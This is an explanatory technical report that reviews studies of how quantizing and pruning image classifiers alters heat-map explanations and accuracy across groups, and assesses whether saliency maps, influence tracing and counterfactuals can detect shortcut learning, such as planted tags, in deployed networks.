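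A gradient map can change even when the network's output barely changes. For example, if rounding changes one step in a network from ReLU(x − 1.99) to ReLU(x − 2.01), then at x = 2 the step's output falls from 0.01 to 0, which barely affects the logits. But the gradient falls from 1 to 0, so the image region that determines x can vanish from the map. Covering that region would make almost no difference to the output of either the original or the rounded network.

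### Five networks at INT8 and INT4

In a July 2026 paper, Rabbi and colleagues compared heat maps before and after quantization. They adapted five networks to tell pizza from steak, using 1,250 photographs, and to sort 1,000 photographs of vehicles labelled "bike" or "bicycle". They rounded only the weights and kept the feature maps in floating point, so the gradients still existed. However, the networks differed from the fully integer versions that many microcontrollers run.

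The paper's rounding method chooses each neuron's low-precision weights to keep the layer's output close to the original. It can allow opposite errors in two weights if they cancel out, as in the leaf example. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the original network's heat maps and those of the quantized versions.

| Network | Grad-CAM, INT8 | Grad-CAM, INT4 | LIME, INT8 | LIME, INT4 |
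|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

DenseNet161's maps hardly changed, while EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps changed almost completely. At INT8, the top 20% of each LIME map overlapped with the original by 0.799 for DenseNet161 and by 0.143 for EfficientNet-B0, which is little more than chance. The result for MobileNetV2 depends on the explanation method, with a correlation of 0.811 for Grad-CAM and 0.384 for LIME.

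Rabbi and colleagues recommend DenseNet161 where explanations matter most, but its size makes that recommendation of little use for a small device. With a two-class output, DenseNet161 has about 26 million parameters, 12 times as many as MobileNetV2. Its weights take up about 13 MB even at INT4, compared with 2.2 MB for MobileNetV2 at INT8.

Quantization may have harmed EfficientNet-B0's predictions as well as its heat maps. In one example photograph, its confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at INT8, only slightly above chance for two classes. Rabbi and colleagues describe the overall loss of accuracy as marginal but give no figures for individual networks, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy EfficientNet-B0 lost.

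Rounding may not explain all of the differences either. DenseNet161's INT8 and INT4 Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.995 with each other, higher than either had with the original's maps. INT4 steps are 17 times as wide as INT8 steps over the same range, so rounding alone would probably leave the INT8 maps much closer to the original's than the INT4 maps. Perhaps another part of the conversion affected both versions.

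### How much of the change came from LIME

Some of the change in the LIME maps may come from LIME's random masks. Repeated runs on the unquantized networks would have measured this noise, but Rabbi and colleagues report none. They also don't give the number of masks or say whether they used the same masks for both versions of a network.

Variation between LIME runs could matter a great deal for MobileNetV2. If two runs on the same network had a correlation of only 0.5, even a perfect conversion would score 0.5. In that case, if the noise were equally strong in both versions, the measured 0.384 would correspond to about 0.384 / 0.5 = 0.77 without noise, close to the 0.811 for Grad-CAM.

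DenseNet161's correlation of 0.987 doesn't rule this out. If the software used the same masks for the original and quantized versions, two networks with nearly identical outputs would get nearly identical maps, however noisy LIME was. The noise can also vary between networks, because a linear model fits some of them worse than others. A fair test would use the same masks for both versions, repeat the calculation with several sets of masks, and compare the change due to quantization with the change due to new masks.

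### Why the faithfulness scores barely moved

Rabbi and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Network and method | Original | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161, Grad-CAM | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.364 |
| DenseNet161, LIME | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| MobileNetV2, Grad-CAM | 0.312 | 0.332 | 0.293 |
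| MobileNetV2, LIME | 0.056 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| EfficientNet-B0, LIME | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.141 |

Most scores changed little, although MobileNetV2's LIME score nearly tripled at INT8. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that quantization does not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. The scores don't establish this, because a map can remain faithful to a network that has changed. Suppose removing the leaf lowers the original network's score from 0.90 to 0.50, and removing the soil lowers the quantized network's score by the same amount. If each map ranks the decisive region first, the maps highlight different regions but have the same deletion area.

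A better test would be to delete regions from the quantized network's input in the order given by the original network's map. If the score falls as quickly as it does with the quantized network's own map, the original map still locates evidence that the quantized network uses. If the score falls much more slowly, the quantized network now depends on other regions.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Because the deletion test ended in black and the insertion test started from a blurred photograph, even a random order could have a positive score. Rabbi and colleagues don't report a score for a random order, so it is unclear whether MobileNetV2's original LIME maps, which scored 0.056, did better than chance.

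Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at photographs that the original network classified correctly and the quantized one did not. The two networks' Grad-CAM maps differed most on these photographs, with average correlations between −0.626 and −0.051 at INT8 for the food photographs. The researchers take this as a sign that the wrong predictions came from different regions of the image. But in a two-class network, evidence for one class is usually evidence against the other. If each map explains its own network's prediction, the maps would be nearly opposite even if quantization had hardly changed the network and had shifted the logits just enough to change the predicted class. Computing both maps for the same class would avoid this problem.

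### Rounding errors in early layers

In *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, a 2025 workshop paper from KAIST, Chung, Kim and Choi quantized networks to 4 bits one layer at a time to find where rounding does the most harm. They worked from the image towards the output, computing new heat maps after each layer. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on 500 ImageNet photographs, using Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

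In ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, rounding errors from the early layers did more harm to the heat maps, even though distortion of the feature maps grew fastest in the deeper layers. The researchers had expected the heat maps to change most where this distortion was greatest. One plausible reason for the result is that an early error passes through every later layer. The measure of distortion may also mislead, since it averages the size of the errors without comparing them with the layer's typical values. An error of 0.1 matters more where values are around 0.2 than where they are around 10.

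The order of the experiment could also make early layers look worse than they are. Suppose every layer adds the same amount of unrelated noise to the map, with half the variance of the original map. After n layers, the correlation with the original would be

r = 1 / √(1 + 0.5n)

It would drop from 1 to 0.82 after the first layer, then to 0.71, 0.63 and 0.58. The first layer would appear to do the most damage even though all the layers contributed equally. Quantizing each layer alone, or working backwards from the output, would show whether the early layers are really more sensitive.

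Chung and colleagues suggest keeping early layers at higher precision. This would take little extra storage in MobileNetV2, whose first convolution has only 864 weights. Storing them at INT8 instead of INT4 adds 432 bytes, though the device's software has to support mixed precision.

LRP maps changed least in these tests but, as with Eigen-CAM, they may be stable because they don't reflect changes in the network. Chung and colleagues also claim that quantized networks increasingly focus on irrelevant features, but their evidence is a set of example images. They did not measure how much of each map fell on the object, and they give no accuracy figures for the 4-bit networks. If a network no longer recognises the object, a map that highlights something else may be accurate.

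### Pruned networks and their maps

Studies of pruning have reached different conclusions depending on the explanation method and the share of weights removed. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and repeatedly removed its smallest weights. After each round, they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, even with 70% of the weights removed.

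The researchers measured how faithful the heat maps were by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with averages of their neighbours and recording how quickly accuracy fell. Plain gradient maps were most faithful at about 20% pruning. Integrated Gradients maps hardly changed up to 20%, improved beyond 30% and were most faithful at 50% to 70%, but they showed more background noise at those higher levels.

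Suwal and colleagues also grouped patches of parachute photographs by the patterns the network responded to. At 30% pruning and above, they saw more groups that mixed parachutes with water and unrelated textures, and concluded that the network relied more on backgrounds. They judged this by eye and for only one class. They also retrained the network each time, so some of the differences may have come from retraining.

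Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about light pruning. In *Smaller is Better*, they removed 10% to 20% of the weights from traffic-sign classifiers and reported clearer and more faithful maps. Their measure of how concentrated the maps were hardly supports the claim of clarity, because it never changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they pruned a VGG-16 after training. On American signs, accuracy usually fell faster for the pruned networks when the top-ranked pixels were removed, but on German signs the accuracy curves for pruned and unpruned networks overlapped.

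A faster fall in accuracy during the deletion test doesn't necessarily mean a better heat map. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer and ran the test twice on each version, once removing pixels in the map's order and once in random order. The study also included an unpruned copy that received the same extra training as the pruned ones.

| Network | Deletion area, map's order | Deletion area, random order | Advantage of the map |
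|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
| Unpruned, trained further | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 |
| 70% pruned, trained further | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| 90% pruned, trained further | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

The 90% pruned network's maps were hardly better than chance. Removing the pixels they highlighted lowered its score faster than any other network's, which would usually mean its maps were by far the best, but removing random pixels lowered the score almost as fast. Pruning had made the network fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the network's internal values with their averages, the original kept 76% of its accuracy and the 90% pruned version kept 2%.

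Neither of the studies led by Suwal reports results for removing pixels in a random order, so fragility could explain some of their gains. In the traffic-sign study, for example, Suwal and colleagues single out a pruned ResNet because its accuracy falls sharply as they remove pixels. But this network had not been retrained, and its accuracy had already dropped from 98.3% to 89.1% before they removed any.

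It is just as important to compare the pruned model with an unpruned copy that has had extra training. Zhang's original network had an insertion area of 0.599, the 70% pruned version had 0.662, and the unpruned copy with extra training had 0.708. Pruning therefore lowered the score, though a comparison with the original network alone would suggest that it raised it. The unpruned copy scored higher than the original partly because further training made it more confident.

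Zhang tested transformers with about 86 million parameters, far larger than most networks on small devices, and removed individual weights rather than whole channels. These effects may be larger or smaller in a small convolutional network, but the two controls are just as easy to run on one.

### Uneven losses of accuracy

Pruning can also reduce accuracy far more on some kinds of images than on others. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks at each level of pruning. They counted the ImageNet classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average, and the images for which the networks' most common prediction changed after pruning.

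| Version | Average accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images with a new usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| INT8, integers only | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The original networks averaged 76.68% accuracy. At Hooker and colleagues' 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance, so the 58 that passed with 16-bit weights are weak evidence of a real effect. The INT8 count is modest, and the count for 90% pruning is very large.

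Many of the images with new labels were difficult to begin with. The original networks classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. In a survey with 85 participants, 43.6% of such images required a choice between very similar classes, compared with 8.9% of other images. Heavy pruning also made the networks more sensitive to noise. At 90% pruning, their accuracy on photographs with one common kind of sensor noise was 40% lower, in relative terms, than that of the original networks.

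*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) then studied networks that predict whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but errors rose unevenly across groups. The pruned networks' error rates below are calculated from the relative increases the paper reports.

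| Error | Original | 95% pruned | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men wrongly labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
| Women wrongly labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.9% | 8% |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.8% | 40% |

The 50% increase starts from a very low rate and amounts to less than half a percentage point. If pruning had strengthened a shortcut from sex to hair colour, the networks should have wrongly labelled fewer men as blond and missed fewer blond women, but both errors became more common. INT8 quantization changed the usual label of 414 photographs, compared with 5,057 for 95% pruning.

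Later work showed that heavy pruning does not always do this much harm. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) measured how much a network exaggerates a link between attributes in the data. For example, if women are 94% of the blond people in the test photographs but 97% of those the network labels blond, the exaggeration is 0.03. They found no significant increase with 90% to 95% of the weights removed, but the exaggeration rose for some attributes between 95% and 99.5%.

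Iofinova and colleagues removed the smallest weights across the whole network, rather than the same share from every layer, and trained for longer. They credit these choices for their pruned networks being as accurate as the originals. Their main networks also learned 40 attributes at once, which made bias less likely. An unpruned network trained only on "oval face" exaggerated that attribute's link with sex by 0.15, compared with 0.04 for joint training. Classifiers on small devices often have only one task, so their bias may be closer to that of the network trained on a single attribute.

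Zhang found that pruning still harms some classes more than others in newer networks. Removing 70% of a transformer's weights without retraining reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Zhang had previously identified a small set of internal values that was enough to reproduce the original network's decisions about alligators, and restoring the removed weights that connected those values brought accuracy back to 92%. Even after retraining, pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by an average of 20.1 points per class, and classes that depended on larger sets of internal values tended to lose more.

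### Which file to audit

The heat-map studies of quantization and pruning described here did not use object outlines to compare reliance on the background before and after conversion, so they can't show whether a smaller network depends more on, for example, the grass around a cow. Angelakis's qZACH-ViT had the most stable heat maps, which hardly changed after INT8 conversion, but that network had already been trained with simulated rounding.

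These findings are another reason to audit the exact file that will run on the device. Rabbi and colleagues note that INT8 maps usually stay closer to the original network's maps, but that INT4 maps can still explain the decisions of the network that produced them. For someone checking a camera, the deployed network's decisions matter most. A tester who can only compute gradient maps on the floating-point version can use them to decide what to test, but not to rule out reliance on backgrounds or compression noise in the deployed file.

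Testing the original file as well as the quantized one helps to find the cause of a fault. Suppose backgrounds from other classes lower the average margin more than same-class backgrounds do, by an extra 0.5 in the original and an extra 2.7 in the quantized version. The conversion has increased reliance on the background, and the engineer can try other calibration images, higher precision in some layers or quantization-aware training. If the extra drop is about 2.7 in both files, the network learned the shortcut before conversion, and the training photographs need attention. If it is 0.5 in both but the heat maps differ, the difference between the maps probably comes from the explanation method or from changes unrelated to the background.

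The original file also helps find rare failures. Hooker and colleagues propose that people review the images on which the original and smaller networks disagree, which can be found without labels. An engineer can run both files on photographs from the field and review the disagreements, although this won't reveal a shortcut that both files share. Changing the calibration images, the precision or the compiler produces a new file, which needs its own audit.

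## Whether heat maps reveal shortcuts nobody suspected

Background swaps and JPEG quality sweeps test for a cue the engineer already suspects. The main argument for using heat maps to detect shortcuts is that the engineer doesn't need to suspect a particular cue first. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to find the copyright tag in the horse photographs and the padding in the aeroplane images.

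These successes don't show how often heat maps work, because shortcuts that the maps don't reveal usually stay unknown. Measuring the success rate requires networks with known faults.

### Networks with a planted shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such networks for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis and recognising ten dog breeds. They used a ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, this class was "pre-puberty", so a network could learn to give that answer whenever the tag was present.

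Adebayo and colleagues checked that a network had learned the shortcut by adding the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to a class other than the signal's. The spurious score is the share of these images that then switch to the signal's class. If 180 of 200 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Many real shortcuts probably score between these cut-offs, where the study has no results.

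They tested four gradient methods. Two were plain input gradients and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, here 50 of them, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass. Three measures compare the resulting maps using SSIM:

- Known-signal detection compares the spurious network's map for an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
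- Cause for concern compares the two networks' maps for an image without the signal. A high value means that the spurious network's map looks normal.
- False alarm compares the two networks' maps for an image containing the signal. A high value means that the normal network also appears to rely on it. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

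| Signal and measure | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal network against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
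| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well but not the blur, for which known-signal detection never exceeded 0.35. The result for the tag is weaker than it looks, because the maps of normal networks also resembled the ideal map. For the dog breeds, plain gradients scored 0.71 with spurious networks and 0.76 with normal ones, so a bright tag was little evidence that the network used it. SSIM may exaggerate this problem, since two mostly dark maps agree wherever both are dark.

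Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps can't reveal an unknown signal in images that lack it. The cause-for-concern values support this less clearly. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the tasks, so the two networks' maps differed on ordinary images. But two normal networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, and a tester usually has only one network. A simpler argument for the conclusion is that a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image.

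The study does support using these maps to confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. The tester has to choose an image with the suspected signal and compute the map for the class it predicts. For the hospital tag, this means a tagged X-ray and the class "pre-puberty".

### A test with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of two randomly assigned groups learned about possible shortcuts beforehand.

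One group of participants received SmoothGrad maps, and a second received only the predictions. A third received scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the tester defines with example images, such as pictures containing a tag. The fourth received the training images that most influenced each prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Information provided | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
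|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the spurious network. People who received heat maps rated it one point lower than people who received only predictions, but their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, with or without the warning. Many of them would not have stopped the network from being released.

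This test of gradient methods by Adebayo and colleagues did not include CAM or Grad-CAM. CAM avoids some of the noise in pixel gradients, and on a suitable network it divides the logit exactly, so it might have produced fewer false alarms for the tag. It could not have marked a tag that wasn't in the picture, as a later experiment with Grad-CAM confirmed.

### Randomizing the weights

Before relying on any heat map, a tester can check whether it depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier study led by Adebayo, introduced a check that replaces the network's weights with random numbers and compares the new map with the original. For the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient changes with the weights. If a method's map hardly changes, it mostly reflects the picture or the network's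 architecture.

The check can randomize all the layers at once, randomize them cumulatively starting from the output, or randomize only one layer. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, lists Guided Backpropagation among those shown by the check to be insensitive to the weights. This fits the table of X-ray results, where Guided Backpropagation's maps for spurious and normal networks on untagged images were about twice as similar as those of the other methods.

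On a small network such as TinyCNN, an engineer can run the layer-by-layer version as follows:

1. Compute maps for about 100 images and record the class that each map explains.
2. Replace the weights of the final linear layer with random numbers of similar size, and recompute the maps for the same classes.
3. Randomize the last convolutional block as well, then the one before it, and continue to the first layer.
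4. After each step, calculate the rank correlation and top-k overlap with the original maps.
5. Repeat with several sets of random numbers.

TinyCNN has six such stages, so each set of random numbers takes at most 700 forward passes, including 100 for the original maps. The engineer needs access to the weights and will usually work on the floating-point version.

In the earlier leaf example, the network's CAM for blight was (1.0, 0.6, 1.5, 4.5), with weights of 0.2 for the leaf map and 1.5 for the soil map. Swapping the two weights, a simple substitute for randomizing them, changes the CAM to (7.5, 4.5, 0.2, 0.6), which has a rank correlation of −0.6 with the original. The Eigen-CAM map stays at (5, 3, 0, 0) because it doesn't use those weights. Eigen-CAM therefore fails at the first step, and so would the live map in Ellis's classroom system.

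Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong places. Angelakis's built-in maps passed easily but predicted very little about the effect of covering patches. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between the maps of a trained transformer and those of its randomized versions, and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model actually uses.

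A map can also change for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell almost to zero once the last layer was randomized, and stayed there. It suggests that random weights may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier.

The choice of images can also affect the result of the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these pictures. When a picture shows a single object on a plain background, maps from very different networks may all mark that object because there is little else to mark. For a field camera, the engineer should therefore run the check on cluttered scenes.

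### A patch that appeared only in training

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (October 2025), Bacha and George adapted a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, but not in any validation or test images. The network learned to use the square as a shortcut for identifying sheep, so it often labelled sheep without the square as cows.

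For one such mistake, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. A tester might have concluded that the network was using the right part of the picture and had confused two similar animals. CAM, a more exact method, would not have helped, because on a ResNet-18 it shows the same positive regions as Grad-CAM.

Bacha and George found the square by tracing the prediction back to the training images. For a training image and a test image, they compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to every weight, then take the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

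influence = cos( gradient for training image, gradient for test image )

A positive value means that a small training step on the first image would also reduce the error on the second, while a negative value means the step would increase it. The most influential training images for the misclassified sheep were sheep with the red square. A second calculation measured how the influence would change with each pixel of the training image, and the resulting heat map highlighted the square.

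They also tested whether these maps mark pixels that matter during training. They took a training image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, kept only the highest-ranked 10% of its pixels, and trained a small network on the result for one more step. The error on the related test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70% of the pixels.

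In another CIFAR-10 experiment, they put a patch on a varying share of the dog training images and added it to test images of ships. As the share increased, the network labelled more of these ships as dogs, and the maps of the training images concentrated more on the patch. This further supports the method, but it doesn't show that the method is better than ordinary heat maps, because the test images contained the patch. The sheep comparison is based on a single displayed mistake.

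Tracing influence is best done on a server and requires the training images, which a company that bought its model may not have. One gradient for TinyCNN takes 773 kB, so storing the gradients for 10,000 training images would take 7.7 GB. A program can instead compute them one at a time and keep only the similarities. Someone also has to look at the influential images and notice what they have in common, which would be difficult if the shortcut were a trace of JPEG compression.

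### Searching for shortcuts in biased data

In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender tested whether grouped heat maps can reveal shortcuts well enough to correct them. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on five tasks. Four had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with a shortcut that matched the class 98% of the time, so each class had only eight training images that contradicted the shortcut. In the fifth task, sorting images of ovarian follicles by stage of growth, size was a natural shortcut because growing follicles are usually larger, but size doesn't determine the stage.

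The validation images contained the same shortcuts, so the networks seemed to work well. Delzer and Bender then measured average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without the shortcut in each class. On the synthetic squares, for example, validation accuracy was 97.5% but average group accuracy was 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve. Accuracy on the worst group was 1.8%.

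The comparison covered five ways of correcting the networks. DFR retrains only the final layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high error. P-ClArC removes the pattern associated with the shortcut from the network's internal values, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that pattern. CFKD adds generated counterexamples to the training data. The table gives average group accuracy in percent on the test images.

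| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, watermark opacity | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour cast | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
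| Growth stage of follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and the results in this table used correct labels. Delzer and Bender then tried to obtain those labels with SpRAy, which worked almost perfectly for the squares but poorly elsewhere. Of the 30 images of unsmiling people that SpRAy labeled as having a bold watermark, only six had one. For blond hair, it produced no usable labels. With SpRAy's labels instead of the correct ones, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is lower than the uncorrected network's accuracy.

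SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by features that nobody had planted: a black bar across some of the tissue images, and the background colour in the portraits. This is evidence that heat maps can reveal unsuspected cues, but in those cases the groupings did not reveal the main shortcut. Even the successful groupings took many attempts with different settings, and a person usually drew the boundaries between groups. Delzer and Bender could recognise a good grouping because they already knew the answer, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge would have reached the same result.

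The ranking of the correction methods is less certain than the failures of SpRAy. Each task had one starting network, and the validation sets for the four artificially biased tasks contained only two images from each rare group, so choosing the best version of a network involved a lot of luck. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images the network had already memorised.

### Generated counterexamples

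Sidney Bender and other researchers introduced CFKD in a 2023 workshop paper, and Bender and colleagues extended it in October 2025. In CFKD, a generative model produces a counterfactual, which is a photograph changed just enough for the classifier to choose a different class. A teacher, who can be a person, then decides whether the true class has changed. For example, the classifier might stop labeling a woman "blond" after the generative model removes her makeup. Her hair is still blond, so the picture is a counterexample. CFKD adds it to the training data with the label "blond" and retrains the classifier.

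The teacher needs to recognise blond hair but doesn't need to suspect makeup beforehand. Counterfactuals can also reveal cues that a heat map can't show clearly. A classifier that relied on the size of a follicle and one that relied on its cells could both produce a heat map centred on the follicle. Counterfactuals for the first classifier would change the follicle's size, while those for the second would change its cells. In the examples Bender and colleagues show, the counterfactuals changed the size before the correction and the cells afterwards.

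The teacher's answers also determine when to stop. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the teacher agrees on 40 of 200, feedback accuracy is 0.20, which means that most of the classifier's decisions can be reversed without changing the real class. This stopping rule is useful when the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images.

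The method depends heavily on the generator. On the squares, average group accuracy was 94.5% with the generator that Bender and colleagues chose and 88.1% with another. With two others it was 51.1%, no better than before the method was applied. On the tissue images, two of the alternatives made the classifier worse. The teacher also matters, since accuracy on the squares fell to chance when the teacher gave random answers.

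The 2026 study doesn't independently confirm these results, because Delzer and Bender also worked on the 2025 paper and CFKD's five scores in the table are identical in both. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, and the other methods did not have this help. CFKD also failed in a version of the tissue task with a weaker link between hospital and diagnosis, where it left average group accuracy at 75.4%, while DFR raised it to 81.8%.

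Generating counterfactual pictures takes far more computation than a small device can provide, but running the model on them does not. An engineer can generate the pictures on a server, then run the quantized model on each original and its altered copy. If the quantized model also changes its answer when only the makeup changes, it has the fault too.

This method would probably miss compression traces. Delzer and Bender explain that a useful counterfactual has to differ visibly from the original, so generators are designed to avoid the faint pixel noise that can also change a network's answer. JPEG distortion is often just as faint, so even if the generator reproduced it, a teacher comparing the two pictures might see no difference.

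### Hypothesis first, then intervention

Defenders of heat maps can accept most of these findings. They see a map as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the image directly. Lapuschkin and colleagues worked this way with the copyright tag. When maps are used this way, the false alarms in the X-ray study are less serious, because a tester who wrongly suspects a tag loses only the time spent checking it.

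The spurious score is a convenient check because it needs neither gradients nor a second network. If the heat maps suggest that a waste sorter relies on a price sticker, the engineer can paste the sticker onto 500 pictures that lack it and count how many switch to the suspected class. This takes 1,000 forward passes, or about 12 seconds at MobileNetV2's speed on a Jetson Nano. Pasting a blank patch of the same size in the same place instead shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the picture.

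With this approach, a tester still has to come across the clue. If 1% of a class's images contain a tag, the tester has to examine 299 randomly chosen maps for a 95% chance of including at least one with the tag. The tester also has to notice the tag and recognise that it shouldn't matter. Participants in the 2022 study often failed to reject a spurious network even with maps. Grouping the maps reduces the number to examine, but Delzer and Bender's results suggest that it works best for simple cues.

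To find cues that heat maps can't suggest, the engineer has to run tests without a hypothesis. A quality sweep can detect reliance on compression even when every map looks sensible, and similar tests can vary blur, colour and object size. Photographs from a new source can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, as the unmarked sheep did, although the fall in accuracy doesn't reveal the cause. These tests can still miss a cue that is present in every available photograph of a class if nobody thinks to vary it.
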